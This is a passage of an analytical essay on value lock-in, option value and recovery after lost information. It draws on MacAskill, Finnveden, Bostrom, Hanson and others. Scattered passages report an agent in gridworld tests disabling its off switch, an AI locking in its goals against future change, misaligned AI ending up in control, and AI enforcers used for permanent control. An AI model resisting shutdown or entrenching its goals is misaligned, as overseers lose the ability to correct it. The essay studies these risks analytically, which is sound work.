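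Liebowitz and Margolis (1995), in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, doubt that people get stuck with an inferior technology very often. The owner of a better one could sell it below cost to the first adopters and recover the money later. They accept that history shapes outcomes and that people sometimes regret them. But they call an outcome inefficient only if people could have avoided it with what they knew at the time, or could still correct it for less than the correction is worth. They argue that such errors are rare.

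The evidence for lock-in is mixed. The QWERTY keyboard is the most famous example, but Liebowitz and Margolis cite studies in which the rival Dvorak layout is at most 2–6% more efficient. The ergonomics expert Donald Norman puts the gap at about 10%. Puffert accepts that switching to Dvorak would probably cost more than it gained.

Britain's small coal wagons are a better example of waste. Research that Puffert cites found that replacing them would have cut the railways' operating costs by about 56%. But the railways would have saved little until most of the wagons were gone, and the collieries owned many of them. The wagons survived until the government nationalized both industries after the Second World War. Britain's Great Western Railway gave up its unusual track gauge in 1892, but Spain has kept its own, partly because conversion would cost an estimated $5 billion.

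A strong enough authority can end this kind of lock-in by making everyone switch together, as Sweden did in 1967 when it moved all its traffic to the other side of the road. The arguments about AI concern a different danger, in which the strong authority itself prevents change.

### The argument from artificial general intelligence

Finnveden and colleagues assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. They argue that AGI would make it feasible to build an institution that pursues a chosen goal for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years. They mostly discuss whether such an institution could be built, and only briefly whether anyone would want to build it. Some steps in their argument are engineering claims, while others depend on who holds power and how they use it.

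| Step | Kind of claim |
|---|---|
| Store a detailed goal | Engineering |
| Keep the stored copy intact | Engineering |
| Build AI systems that pursue the goal | Engineering |
| Detect and correct drift | Engineering, plus a political choice about which questions to suppress |
| Give the systems power to enforce the goal | Political |
| Keep rivals from overturning it | Political, with engineering for surveillance |
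| Survive natural disasters | Engineering |

A written text can't store a goal in enough detail, because once its authors die, nobody can ask them about cases they never considered. Finnveden and colleagues suggest storing a mind that can answer, such as a digital copy of a human brain or an AI that has discussed difficult cases at length with the institution's founders. This partly avoids an objection in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), which argues that values are too complex and implicit to write down as a mathematical formula. The same paper holds that language models have learned people's implicit values from text, and a stored mind would need only this kind of knowledge.

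Keeping the copy intact is the easiest step. If each copy of a bit has an independent 1% chance of flipping between checks, a majority vote among three copies is wrong about 0.03% of the time, and a vote among five about 0.001%. An earthquake could destroy every copy in one building, so the institution would also keep copies in many places and replace any it lost.

Building AI that reliably pursues a chosen goal is an unsolved problem. Finnveden and colleagues think that a dominant institution would face an easier version of it. The institution would need only human-level systems, and it could ban competing ones, which would let it use slow and expensive methods. The AI's values would only need to roughly match the founders' values. If the problem stays unsolved while AI grows more capable, they expect misaligned AI to end up in control, rather than human affairs continuing as they are now.

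Error correction preserves the stored goal, but an AI that acts in the world has to keep learning, and learning may change its goal. The institution could therefore start a fresh copy of the original AI whenever it faced an important decision. It could brief several copies in different ways to see if they agreed, and have less experienced copies supervise more experienced ones. MacAskill compares this to conjuring the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution, instead of leaving it to the Supreme Court.

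These checks work best against random drift. If the founders' instructions contained a mistake, every copy would contain it too, and each reset would restore it. The fresh copy also has to learn about a new situation before it can judge it. Suppose a constitution protects all "persons", and its stored interpreter has no information about digital minds. It might extend protection to them if it first learned about their capacities, but refuse if it first learned how easily people could copy them, and it is unclear which answer, if either, would be drift.

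Finnveden and colleagues would treat such disagreement between copies as a warning sign. An institution that feared drift enough could then avoid the question by banning the technology or line of philosophy that raised it. Finnveden and colleagues are especially confident that a civilization could stay stable for millions of years on Earth if it was willing to stagnate. A serious drawback is that everyone else would have to accept the ban.

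Past regimes relied on soldiers and police who could refuse orders or stage a coup. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect rulers to find it much easier to secure permanent loyalty from AI supporters than from human ones, but someone first has to put AI in charge of the army. The argument assumes that one power already dominates the world, or that a large majority of its economic and military powers agree to set up the institution. MacAskill thinks it reasonably likely that a dominant power will arise within decades of AGI. Finnveden and colleagues think getting different actors to agree is a much larger obstacle than cost.

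Even so, the cost of holding off rivals could be large. Finnveden and colleagues estimate that in 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent computing power similar to a human brain's. At that price, assigning an AI guard to each of eight billion people around the clock would cost about $700 trillion a year, about seven times the world's annual output. If the price fell 300-fold, the top of the range they give for a past decade, the cost would be about $2.3 trillion a year. They think much less surveillance would be enough, as long as it stopped people from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power or leaving to settle space.

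Natural disasters are a smaller threat. Ord puts the natural risk of extinction or unrecoverable collapse at about 1 in 10,000 per century. At that rate, humanity would have a 37% chance of lasting a million years. An AI civilization should do better because it can't catch diseases and could run on nuclear power if an asteroid blocked sunlight. It would have to leave Earth to last beyond the next billion years or two. It might then meet a stronger alien civilization, which Finnveden and colleagues consider the most likely way for an otherwise stable order to end.

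"AGI and Lock-in" presents the steps in its argument about storage and outside threats as solid, and those about alignment and drift as less certain because it can't rule out every source of change. It gives at least a 20% probability that a society could be made stable for a trillion years. This estimate covers only feasibility once AGI exists. It doesn't include the chance that a dominant power will arise, want such an institution and choose a goal for it, which engineering can't determine.

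### Other things that could stop change

MacAskill adds several mechanisms, each of which would remove something that has caused change in the past, such as death. He imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. It is unclear how much difference immortality would make. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan's view that succession was by far the largest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But they also cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg indicating that, without aging, the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer.

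The economist Robin Hanson (2022) points out in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that firms, cities and nations are roughly immortal, yet their values often change greatly. He adds that software doesn't age biologically either, but it still has to be altered and "consistently rots".

Rulers who accept that they will die could still preserve their values by designing their successors. A regime that designed its citizens to approve of it wouldn't need to monitor them. Values could also become permanent without a dictator, if people kept giving new beings the moral views of the day. MacAskill recalls Max Planck's idea that science advances as older scientists die and newcomers replace them. If morality advances the same way, designing each new generation to agree with the last could end moral progress.

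People may also become able to edit their own minds. A religious believer could make their faith immune to evidence, or make themselves permanently want to obey a teacher. In terms of Markov decision processes, such a person would be choosing to enter an absorbing state, which they could never leave. This matters for everyone else if that person holds power for a very long time.

The remaining mechanisms reduce disruption from outside. At "technological maturity", people would have made every major discovery, so no new invention could upset the balance of power. If power became concentrated in one group, no competitor would force it to change. A dictator would never have to hear an opposing argument. MacAskill expects that people who become dictators will be unusually likely to be sadistic or psychopathic. This is one of his more convincing claims about the direction of a lasting effect,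 because it gives a reason to expect a worse future and not just a different one.

Change could also stop in a world with many powers, if defending territory became much easier than taking it. MacAskill thinks this is plausible in space. A few minutes or hours of the sun's total energy output could launch small probes at nearly the speed of light to every star system in the galaxy and to other galaxies. If star systems are easy to defend, whoever gets them first could keep them indefinitely. Defenders have had the advantage before, with castles and later with trenches, but attackers eventually found ways to overcome both. A defensive advantage could therefore stop change permanently only if defenders still have it when there is nothing left to invent.

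Finally, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect advanced AI to let countries make commitments they can't withdraw, such as a promise to retaliate against an attack even if doing so hurts them too. Countries would give up their options deliberately, since a threat deters better when nobody can call it off.

### Lock-in escape velocity

A regime wouldn't need all these technologies at the start. MacAskill describes a world government that is secure for 10 years, uses that time to make itself secure for another 20, and then for another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Finnveden and colleagues point out that an institution can build up its stability in stages and decide exactly what to preserve as it goes along.

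Whether this leads to permanence depends on how quickly the danger shrinks. If r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on are the chances of losing power in each period, given that the regime has lasted until then,

chance of never losing power = (1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂) × (1 − r₃) × …

If the chance is 10% in the first period and then halves each period, the product settles at about 81%, but if the chance stays at 10%, the product shrinks toward zero. The table also shows two cases in between.

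| Chance of losing power in each period | Still in power after 10 periods | After 100 | After 1,000 | Forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 10% | 35% | 0.003% | almost 0 | 0 |
| 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on (10% divided by the period's number) | 74% | 59% | 47% | 0 |
| Halves each period, but never falls below 0.1% | 81% | 74% | 30% | 0 |
| Halves each period | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |

A regime has some chance of lasting forever only if all its future risks add up to a finite total. In the last row they add up to 20%. A steady risk from any source, however small, makes the total infinite. Slow drift in the AI's goals could pose such a risk, as could a danger nobody has thought of.

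But an effect can matter without lasting forever. In MacAskill's example, the periods also get longer. If the first is 10 years and each one is twice as long as the one before, 17 periods cover about 1.3 million years. Even with a constant 10% risk of ending in each period, the regime would have a 17% chance of lasting that long. Finnveden and colleagues count value lock-in as important if it lasts for millions of years, a much easier standard to meet than permanence.

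### Constant flux and the wash-out objection

Almost nothing people did in the distant past seems to have fixed the course of history. MacAskill replies that this could still change, since a roulette ball also moves unpredictably until it settles into a slot. The comparison helps only if something slows history down as friction slows the ball. Finnveden and colleagues try to show this by examining what ended past regimes. Foreign armies ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years, and other governments fell to rebellions or changed when their leaders died. A world government with loyal AI and immortal leaders would face none of these threats. Their argument is a good reason not to rely on the historical record alone, but they don't claim to have listed every cause of change.

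Hanson doubts that any single power will take over. He writes that a world of competing immortals is easy to imagine, and that competition would keep changing which values were common. A reader made a similar objection to *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, MacAskill's summary of the essay. If several immortal institutions with conflicting values fought each other, natural selection would continue, and the outcome would be no more settled than the course of evolution. MacAskill's argument about defense covers the case where they can't conquer each other, but not a world in which attacking stays worthwhile.

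The wash-out objection holds that the effects of present actions fade over time. Page gives the conditions under which this is true. If a process has a finite number of states, the chances of moving between them never change, and it can get from any state to any other, then a result he calls the Ergodic Theorem implies that its long-run behavior is the same wherever it started.

Suppose a free society has a 10% chance of becoming authoritarian each century, and an authoritarian one has a 5% chance of becoming free. In the long run, society is free a third of the time. Starting free rather than authoritarian raises the chance of being free by 20 percentage points after 1,000 years, but by only 0.03 points after 5,000.

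MacAskill's mechanisms would break the theorem's conditions by changing the chances of transition or by making some transitions one-way. They could also have lasting effects without making change impossible. If both chances fell to one in a million per century, the theorem would still apply, but after a million years the starting point would still make a difference of 98 percentage points to the probability of each state.

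Many who accept the objection make an exception for extinction. MacAskill argues that extinction is less of an exception than they think. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he gives a better than even chance that another species would eventually build a civilization. If none did, he thinks it about 50% likely that aliens would settle this part of the universe. If both chances were 50%, there would be a 25% chance that the region stayed empty. Preventing extinction would then be worth 75% less than it first seems, provided the replacements were as good as humanity's descendants. Similarly, AI that killed everyone would probably build a civilization of its own, so the long-term case for preventing this depends on judging that civilization to be worse than a human one.

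This argument works well against someone who claims to know that human civilization is better than its replacements but says nobody can compare different human futures. It doesn't work against someone who doubts both judgments, because they can accept that events this century will have permanent effects and still deny that anyone can tell which effects would be good.

### A third of the variance

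MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, and that most of the fall will come from things other than extinction or AI takeover. For comparison, the first draw from the urn reduces the variance of the final maroon share by exactly a third, from 1/12 to 1/18. No later draw reduces it as much, but any final share is still possible after the first draw. A century with that much influence would be extraordinarily important, but two thirds of the variance would remain, so much less would be settled than the phrase "set in stone" in the title of MacAskill's summary suggests.

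The estimate is MacAskill's own judgment and doesn't come from a model. It depends heavily on his view of AI, including his belief that there is a more than one-in-three chance that an "intelligence explosion" will start within ten years. He says he isn't confident that the events he describes will occur.

### Lock-in that nobody plans

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes how values could become fixed without a ruler who wants to fix them. It builds on Arthur's idea of self-reinforcing early events. In its model, institutions influence users, users influence AI, and AI influences institutions. This loop slows moral change and may be harder to escape than one person's fixed opinions. The paper proves that a population's values can converge on a consensus that is worse for most or all of the groups in it. In networks where a few members have very many connections,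 values that become fixed among those members spread to a disproportionate share of the others.

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) offers a more specific scenario, in which AI systems built into government in 2026 still apply that year's values in 2050, although people's values have changed. Meanwhile, human institutions would lose skilled staff. Once too few remained, rebuilding those institutions would compete for funding with AI that did the work better, so no rational institution would pay for it. This is ordinary path dependence, as with the coal wagons, and the scenario is convincing only if replacing the old systems stays too expensive or too hard to coordinate for decades. Governments could presumably update an AI system more easily than replace a country's railway wagons.

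Values could become permanent even if AI remains easy to update, because people would also have to want to update it. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) reviews evidence that values and institutions stabilize each other, and that some differences in values have outlasted the institutions that caused them. If AI shapes what people value, they may see no reason to update it.

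Attempts to prevent lock-in could also cause it. In his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill describes a "lock-in paradox", in which people may need to lock in some institutions to prevent a more complete lock-in. He wants humanity to spend centuries reflecting on its values before doing anything irreversible. Hanson answers that a central power strong enough to limit competition for that long could itself lock in values.

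## Keeping humanity's options open, and what that costs

Humanity can spend centuries reflecting on its values only if it survives, so even people who doubt that the future will be good have a reason to prevent extinction. Survivors can find out whether spreading through space would do more good than harm, and hold back if it wouldn't, while extinction would remove that choice. Bostrom (2013) argues in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* that people may not yet be able to imagine the best outcomes, so preserving their ability to recognize what is valuable and steer towards it has great option value.

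### What it means to lose potential

Bostrom calls a risk existential if it could cause the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth, or the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential" to develop well. Besides extinction, this covers a civilization that never develops the technology it could have, one that develops it but uses it in a badly and irreparably flawed way, and one that starts well but later ruins its prospects. In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) equates losing our potential with "getting locked into a bad set of futures", such as a world with no people or one whose civilization is permanently terrible.

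In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) examines what "potential" could mean. One of her test cases is a global dictatorship that has about a 1% chance of ever falling. Suppose a free future is worth 100 and a future under the dictatorship is worth 0.

| Meaning of "potential" | Potential after the takeover |
|---|---|
| Value of the best future still possible | 100 |
| Expected value | 1 |
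| Expected value if humanity acts as well as it can | close to 100 |

Of these measures of humanity's potential, only expected value registers the catastrophe. The best possible future remains possible after almost any event, even extinction, since a freak quantum fluctuation could in principle bring everyone back. Assuming that humanity will act as well as it can hides the harm of a dictatorship, because a dictator who acted well would step down. Measuring which futures humanity could reach has the same weakness, since it assumes the best policy whether or not anyone will follow it. Greaves concludes that "potential", properly understood, amounts to expected value.

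But expected value can also collapse without any permanent change. Greaves imagines a sadist who creates so many tortured people this century that the loss is as great as extinction, after which life returns to normal. Anyone who wants to exclude this case has to add that the loss must be permanent, because expected value measures how large a loss is, not whether anyone can recover from it.

### An option to stop

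Suppose that expanding into space would be worth +10 or −10 with equal chances, that nobody today can tell which, and that extinction is worth 0. If people survive but can't change course, their future is also worth 0 on average. If later generations can discover the truth and call off the expansion,

stop in every bad case = ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5

stop in half of the bad cases = ½ × 10 + ½ × (½ × 0 + ½ × (−10)) = 2.5

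The option to stop is therefore worth 5 if people use it correctly every time, and half that if they recognize and act on the bad case only half the time. They might also stop by mistake when expansion would have been good. If a is the chance that they stop in the bad case and b the chance that they stop in the good one,

value of the option = 5 × (a − b)

An option is worth nothing if people use it at random, and it does harm if they use it mostly in the good case. Bostrom similarly thinks that giving humanity the means to end its own existence would help only if people were first wise enough not to use it by mistake.

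The owner of wild land who waited for news would use the option personally, but humanity's option passes to people who may have different values. Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, expect later generations to know more, reason better and coordinate better, and perhaps to have better values. But calling off space settlement might mean resisting strong economic incentives and stopping every group that wanted to leave. The decision would require knowledge, good values, unselfishness and coordination. If each had an independent 70% chance of being present, the chance of having all four would be only 24%, and the option in the example would be worth 1.2.

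These conditions are also least likely to hold in the worst futures, where the option would be most useful. Brauner and Grosse-Holz illustrate this with invented numbers for how good or bad space settlement would be. In their example, the people in control either are indifferent to what matters or have exactly the right values, and the right values either focus on preventing suffering or also count happiness.

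| Right values | Indifferent people in control | Good people in control |
|---|---|---|
| Focus on suffering | −100 | −10, or 0 if they stop |
| Count happiness too | −5 | 100 |

If the four cases are equally likely, the option to stop raises the average from −3.75 to −1.25, a gain of 2.5. If somebody could stop the expansion in all three bad cases, the average would rise to 25, a gain of 28.75. The option brings less than a tenth of that gain because only good people use it, and they were going to do little harm anyway. (Averaging across the rows assumes that the two moral views share a scale, which is itself debatable.)

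Brauner and Grosse-Holz put the option's value at 0.07 in a fuller model, where the value of the future had a 90% chance of lying between −0.9 and 0.9. If the future's value followed a bell curve centered on zero, using the option perfectly would be worth about 0.22. The imperfect option therefore keeps about a third of its possible value, which is far from negligible, though the model's inputs are guesses.

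*The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* objects that if the inhabitants of a dystopia had the motivation and coordination to end it, it probably wouldn't be so dystopian. It quotes Anthony DiGiovanni, who adds that groups that settled distant stars before reflecting together might be too far apart to coordinate afterwards. It also quotes Lukas Gloor, who accepts that option value makes preventing extinction considerably more important. Even after long reflection, some risk of terrible outcomes would remain, and later generations will know more about how to reduce it.

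*The expected value of the long term future* presents the problem as a dilemma. If our descendants are selfish, we may not want to give them the choice, and if they are altruistic, we want civilization to continue for reasons more general than option value. This leaves out people between the two extremes. A decent society might harm digital minds because it didn't know they could suffer, then stop when it found out, so its option to change course would be valuable.

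### If someone else would settle space

All of these calculations count extinction as 0, on the assumption that space would then stay empty. If MacAskill is right that another species or aliens would probably take humanity's place, preventing extinction is worth less. With his illustrative discount of 75%, preventing extinction would add only 2.5 if the human future were worth +10. Bostrom is more doubtful that another species on Earth would replace humanity, because many disasters that killed every human would also kill the great apes.

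The discount depends on the newcomers being equally good. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect them to be worse by our standards, because our considered values probably depend partly on human culture and brains. Several readers of their draft disagreed that this was true of their own values. Suppose another civilization has a 75% chance of appearing if humans die out, and would produce half as much good and bad in total as a human one, with half the ratio of good to bad.

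| View of the human future | Good − bad, humans | Good − bad, others | Value of preventing extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 20 − 10 = 10 | 7.5 − 7.5 = 0 | 10 |
| Pessimist | 10 − 20 = −10 | 3 − 12 = −9 | −10 + 0.75 × 9 = −3.25 |

The optimist's estimate doesn't change, while the pessimist's becomes much less negative. Someone who thought both views equally likely would move from 0 to about +3.4, and so would favor preventing extinction. The same reasoning applies to the option to stop. If humans decide that settling space would be bad and stay on Earth, somebody worse may settle it instead.

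### Reflecting first, settling later

The most ambitious plan for keeping options open is the long reflection, a period in which humanity would work out what is valuable before making any irreversible choice of immense importance. *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* quotes a description from the Global Priorities Institute, a research center at Oxford, which gives spreading to the stars as an example of such a choice. Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, cites two proposed lengths, Ord's "centuries (or more)" and MacAskill's "perhaps" a million years.

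How much harm such a wait would do depends on whose interests count. Bostrom calls a delay of several million years "brief", because a civilization would need billions of years to reach even 1% of the resources available to it. But if the reflection also held back medicine, people alive today would lose a lot, as they do in the models of AI timing that count only their interests.

Hanson objects that people would get used to a static world of discussion about values, and many would come to see it as ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could veto every proposal to do so, and it might last forever. He also thinks preventing practically irreversible change everywhere for centuries is inconsistent with anything like the world we know. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* raises the concern that restricting physical progress could weaken people's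 rationality and their capacity for moral progress. That would undermine the plan's purpose, since the later decision-makers are supposed to be wiser. *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* attributes much of the dispute to a difference in values, because Hanson isn't trying to make the future good by present human standards. That may explain why he cares less about the benefits, but it doesn't answer his point about the veto.

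A long reflection also has to prevent irreversible steps for as long as it lasts. Schubert and Garfinkel observe that a movement that keeps getting chances to make a hard-to-reverse decision will almost certainly make it eventually, if the probability of doing so at each chance never falls below some minimum. If the chance that someone ends the reflection by an irreversible act is 1% per century, the reflection has a 37% chance of lasting 10,000 years and about a 0.004% chance of lasting 100,000. For a 90% chance of lasting 10,000 years, the risk would have to stay near 0.1% per century.

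More modest proposals would delay particular decisions. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill suggests restrictions on claiming resources in space. The sun produces about a billion times as much energy as reaches Earth, so a country that captured much of it could come to dominate the others without a war. A treaty could require international agreement before anyone travels beyond the solar system, or take effect only once the space economy reached 1% of the size of Earth's. MacAskill still thinks the world probably won't delay, and Forethought considers it reasonably likely that the outcome will be "seizers keepers", where whoever grabs the resources first holds them indefinitely. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* argues that signing a space treaty now could be a mistake if superintelligent AI would later have helped people write a better one.

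An expiry date would reduce that risk. MacAskill proposes that major new laws and institutions should lapse unless people renew them, perhaps every 20 years or after a set amount of computation. The computation limit would matter more if AI systems did most of the thinking. Thomas Jefferson argued that constitutions and laws naturally expire after 19 years. Intelsat, the project that built the first global communications satellite network, began under interim agreements. Talks on permanent agreements started five years later, and those agreements took effect four years after that. The temporary terms made countries other than the United States more willing to join.

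Intelsat is an encouraging precedent, but its members still had bargaining power when the interim terms expired. If an AI project gave one country overwhelming power within a few years, an expiry clause would probably do little to make that country renegotiate. MacAskill notes that Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan would have substantial bargaining power early on, because they supply essential parts of the chip industry. It would be best to settle what happens when the terms expire while those countries still have that power.

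### Would an advanced AI keep options open anyway?

A more hopeful argument is that any advanced intelligence would preserve options without being forced to. An AI that expects to exist for a very long time can't predict which resources or ideas it will need. It should therefore avoid irreversible acts, and it should protect humans because they produce ideas it might not have on its own.

Uncertainty gives an AI a reason to wait, as it did for the landowner, but a large enough immediate gain outweighs that reason. Suppose an AI can gain 2 by replacing a city with a data center, and the city's people have a 1% chance of producing an idea worth 100 to the AI. Preserving the city has an expected value of 1, so the AI builds the data center. If the chance were 3%, the expected value would be 3 and the AI would spare the city, but only until it could get such ideas while giving up less. Uncertainty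 can therefore make options useful to an AI, but it gives the AI no reason to value them for their own sake.

An AI may also be uncertain only about things that don't matter to people. A commenter on *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed* imagines machines that want to fill the universe with paperclips but first hold a long reflection on whether the paperclips should be green or blue. This reflection keeps the machines' options open but only delays the outcome for humanity.

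An AI's options also don't always coincide with ours. In the gridworld tests, disabling the off switch left the agent with more options and its supervisors with fewer. An AI that predicted its goals might change could also make them permanent, since a later version with different goals would no longer pursue the current ones. MacAskill argues similarly in Forethought's essay on persistent path-dependence that keeping power helps people protect whatever they value.

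An AI that was unsure what is right, and cared about finding out, would have a better reason to leave important questions open. Developers would have to build it that way. MacAskill would like them to, but he expects companies to prefer models whose moral judgments are predictable and uncontroversial.

### Committing on purpose

Anyone who leaves the future open gives less scrupulous people a chance to close it. Suppose a coalition can lock in its own values now, for a future worth 6, or leave matters open, for a future worth 10 unless a rival locks in its values first, in which case the future is worth −10. If q is the chance that the rival does so, staying open is better only if

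10 × (1 − q) − 10 × q > 6

which requires q to be below 20%. MacAskill says that failing to lock in your values "might seem morally reckless" if a fascist regime could take over later, and that a fascist could say the same about communism or liberal democracy. If each side expects the other to move first, both have a reason to hurry, and their fears make each other's more justified.

A binding agreement could remove that reason. MacAskill describes AI-enforced treaties, under which two countries would each build military and police systems that obey the treaty and let the other country verify this. Such a treaty could spare both countries a war, but checking compliance would require a much better understanding of how AI systems work internally. The treaty would also be a deliberate lock-in, at least for as long as it lasted.

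Some permanent commitments are desirable because they protect other choices. If the designers of the vase-breaking robot remove its ability to break vases, it can no longer reach the states with broken vases, but it can always reach the states with intact ones. A permanent ban on slavery or dictatorship similarly takes away an option that a few people could have used to remove nearly everyone else's options. Expiry dates would weaken such protections. A right that had to be renewed every 20 years, with a 95% chance of success each time, would have only about a 60% chance of surviving ten renewals.

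Deciding which commitments belong in this group is difficult. MacAskill thinks explicitly temporary rules are especially suitable for the rights of AI systems, because nobody yet knows what those rights should be. But people who profit from owning AI systems would presumably have a say at each renewal. Bostrom imagines a perfectly reliable genie that offers humanity any future it wants. Even if everyone agreed on the wish, they might choose a future that looked best only at that moment.

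One response is to lock in a way of making decisions rather than a particular outcome. In *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, MacAskill compares this to the US Constitutional Convention, which he thinks locked in a deliberative process that allowed experiments. He calls a society on course for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be, a "viatopia". Forethought compares viatopia to a good education for a teenager who hasn't chosen a career. MacAskill argues that a slightly wrong way of reasoning about morality may correct itself, while those who hold a slightly wrong moral view are more likely to try to preserve it. This favors locking in procedures, but procedures also determine who has power. In *Beyond existential risk*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) argue that how institutions and power become locked in can substantially affect the long-term future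 even without an existential catastrophe.

Any commitment needs someone to enforce it. Bostrom considers a technology that would let almost anyone cause enormous destruction, with no possible defense. Preventing its use could require permanent surveillance of the whole world, and he warns that an authority able to do this could become permanently repressive. An authority that kept the future open by stopping others from locking it in would pose the same danger.

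The rules for ending a restriction matter too. Schubert and Garfinkel discuss the "unilateralist's curse", in which any member of a group can decide for everyone, so a larger group is more likely to act by mistake. Hanson's veto has the opposite problem, because a larger group is more likely to keep a restriction by mistake. If ten powers ban settlement of other star systems, and each has an independent 90% chance of judging correctly whether the ban should end, the chance that all ten agree to end it when they should is only about 35%.

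| Who can end the ban | Chance of ending it when it should stay | Chance of keeping it when it should end |
|---|---|---|
| Any one power | 65% | almost 0 |
| All ten together | almost 0 | 65% |
| Any six or more | 0.01% | 0.2% |

A majority vote looks far better, but real powers would often share the same biases and so make the same errors. It also works only if someone can make the losing side comply. As many as five of the ten powers might want to leave for the stars, and whoever enforced the ban would have to stay stronger than all five combined for as long as it lasted.

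## Whether lost information limits recovery

Plans for keeping options open usually assume that people who change their minds will know what to go back to. If the last copy of a treaty burns, even a unanimous vote can't restore its exact wording. The same problem occurs on a small scale when an agent marks a support ticket "closed" without noting its old status. Anyone can set the ticket back to "open" or "on hold", but nobody knows which is right. Relative reachability would give no penalty for closing the ticket, because it measures whether earlier states can be reached, not whether anyone knows which one to restore.

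### Two pasts with the same record

If two pasts leave the same record, no later process that uses only that record can tell them apart. To prove this, let f(x) be the record that past x leaves, and let R be any method of restoration, which takes a record and gives an answer. Suppose that f(x) = f(y) for two different pasts, x and y. Then

R(f(x)) = R(f(y))

because R has the same input in both cases. Its answer can be right about x or about y, but not about both. Guessing at random doesn't help. The chance of answering "x" and the chance of answering "y" are the same whichever past occurred, and they add up to at most 1. For at least one of the two pasts, R is therefore wrong at least half the time.

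*Representational Acquisition Under Bounded Resources* (Wu, 2026) calls two pasts with the same record a collision. It states the result as "Blank storage cannot undo a collision", since adding empty memory doesn't separate the two pasts. Wu's version also covers people who want only part of the past back, written g(x). A method that always recovers g exists exactly when any two pasts with the same record also have the same g. If they do, R can be a list that gives the one correct answer for each record. The proof is elementary, but most real cases depend on its two conditions: the restorer has only the record, and the missing details matter for what people want back.

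The data-processing inequality extends the idea to partial losses. Mutual information, I(X; Y), measures in bits how much learning Y reduces uncertainty about X. Let X be the past, Y the record, and Z anything that someone produces from Y without further access to X. Then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

The proof counts what Y and Z together reveal about X in two ways:

I(X; Y) + I(X; Z | Y) = I(X; Z) + I(X; Y | Z)

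The vertical bar means "for someone who already knows". Z depends on X only through Y, so Z adds no information about X for someone who already knows Y, and the second term on the left is therefore zero. The last term can't be negative, which gives the inequality. For example, sharpening a blurred photograph can make it easier to read but can't add information about the scene, unless the software also draws on knowledge from other pictures.

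### One number in a thousand

Suppose the original is a number from 000 to 999, all equally likely, and only its last digit survives. A restorer who sees a 7 has a hundred candidates, from 007 to 997, and no reason to prefer any of them. The restorer can name one number for each of the ten possible records, and so can be right about at most ten of the thousand originals:

best chance of success = 10 / 1,000 = 1%

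Greater intelligence or a faster computer doesn't change this. The original contains about 9.97 bits of information and the record 3.32, so 6.64 bits are missing.

The 1% limit applies to any system with ten records, even one that groups the originals unevenly. Nine of the records could each stand for a single number, and the tenth for the other 991. A restorer would then always recover those nine originals but would have to guess among the rest. The success rate is still 1%, although a record in this system contains only about 0.1 bits on average. The number of bits alone therefore doesn't determine how often a restorer succeeds.

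A second record raises the limit only if it separates numbers that the first one leaves together.

| What survives besides the last digit | Distinguishable cases | Best chance |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or blank storage | 10 | 1% |
| Another copy of the last digit | 10 | 1% |
| Whether the number is even | 10 | 1% |
| Whether the number is below 500 | 20 | 2% |
| The first digit | 100 | 10% |
| The first two digits | 1,000 | 100% |

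An unreliable source can help too. A full backup that survives half the time raises the best chance of recovery to 50.5%. A witness who remembers the first two digits correctly 60% of the time, and otherwise names a wrong pair at random, raises it to 60%. The restorer would also do better if some originals were more common than others. Readers fill in a missing letter in a familiar word this way, using what they know from other texts as well as the damaged one.

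The last digit is enough to tell whether the number was even, but it doesn't help to tell whether the number was divisible by three. The best answer to that second question is always "no", which is right 66.6% of the time with or without the record. *Poincaré Meets Bellman* (2025) applies this principle to the memory of learning systems. A system can merge two states without harm if every answer it has to preserve is the same for both, and it can keep other details in a separate "witness buffer". Designers therefore have to know in advance which questions people will ask.

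### What a reset restores

A running system contains a lot of state that nobody has saved. Van Rooyen (2026), in *First-Order Recoverability Collapse in Self-Referential Information Decoders*, distinguishes three kinds of state in a deployed AI system. An operator can restore the trained weights exactly from an archive. The normal flow of work returns whenever the load is manageable. The backlog of unchecked decisions exists only because of the particular run that produced it. A reset clears the backlog and restores only what is in the archive.

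This claim belongs to a model of systems that sometimes have to act before they finish checking. It assumes that some actions permanently rule out alternatives, that checking takes time and has limited capacity, and that every unchecked action produces some entropy. The third assumption is mostly a matter of bookkeeping, since the main results don't depend on how much entropy an action produces. Decisions arrive at random at an average rate λ, and a checker handles them at an average rate μ. If a decision is still unchecked after a time Δt, the system acts on it anyway. In a steady state,

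share of actions taken unchecked = e^(−(μ − λ) × Δt)

With ten checks a minute and a one-minute deadline, this share is 14% if eight decisions arrive per minute and 61% if 9.5 do.

Each unchecked action then creates α further decisions on average, for instance because later steps build on a mistake. These decisions join the queue and cause more missed deadlines. Once every action misses its deadline, outside work arriving at a rate λ₀ produces a total load of λ₀ / (1 − α). With α = 0.5, the total load is twice the outside work, so outside work must fall below half of the checker's capacity before the system can recover. If α is 1 or more, the backlog sustains itself even when no new work arrives, and operators can end it only with a reset or by reducing α.

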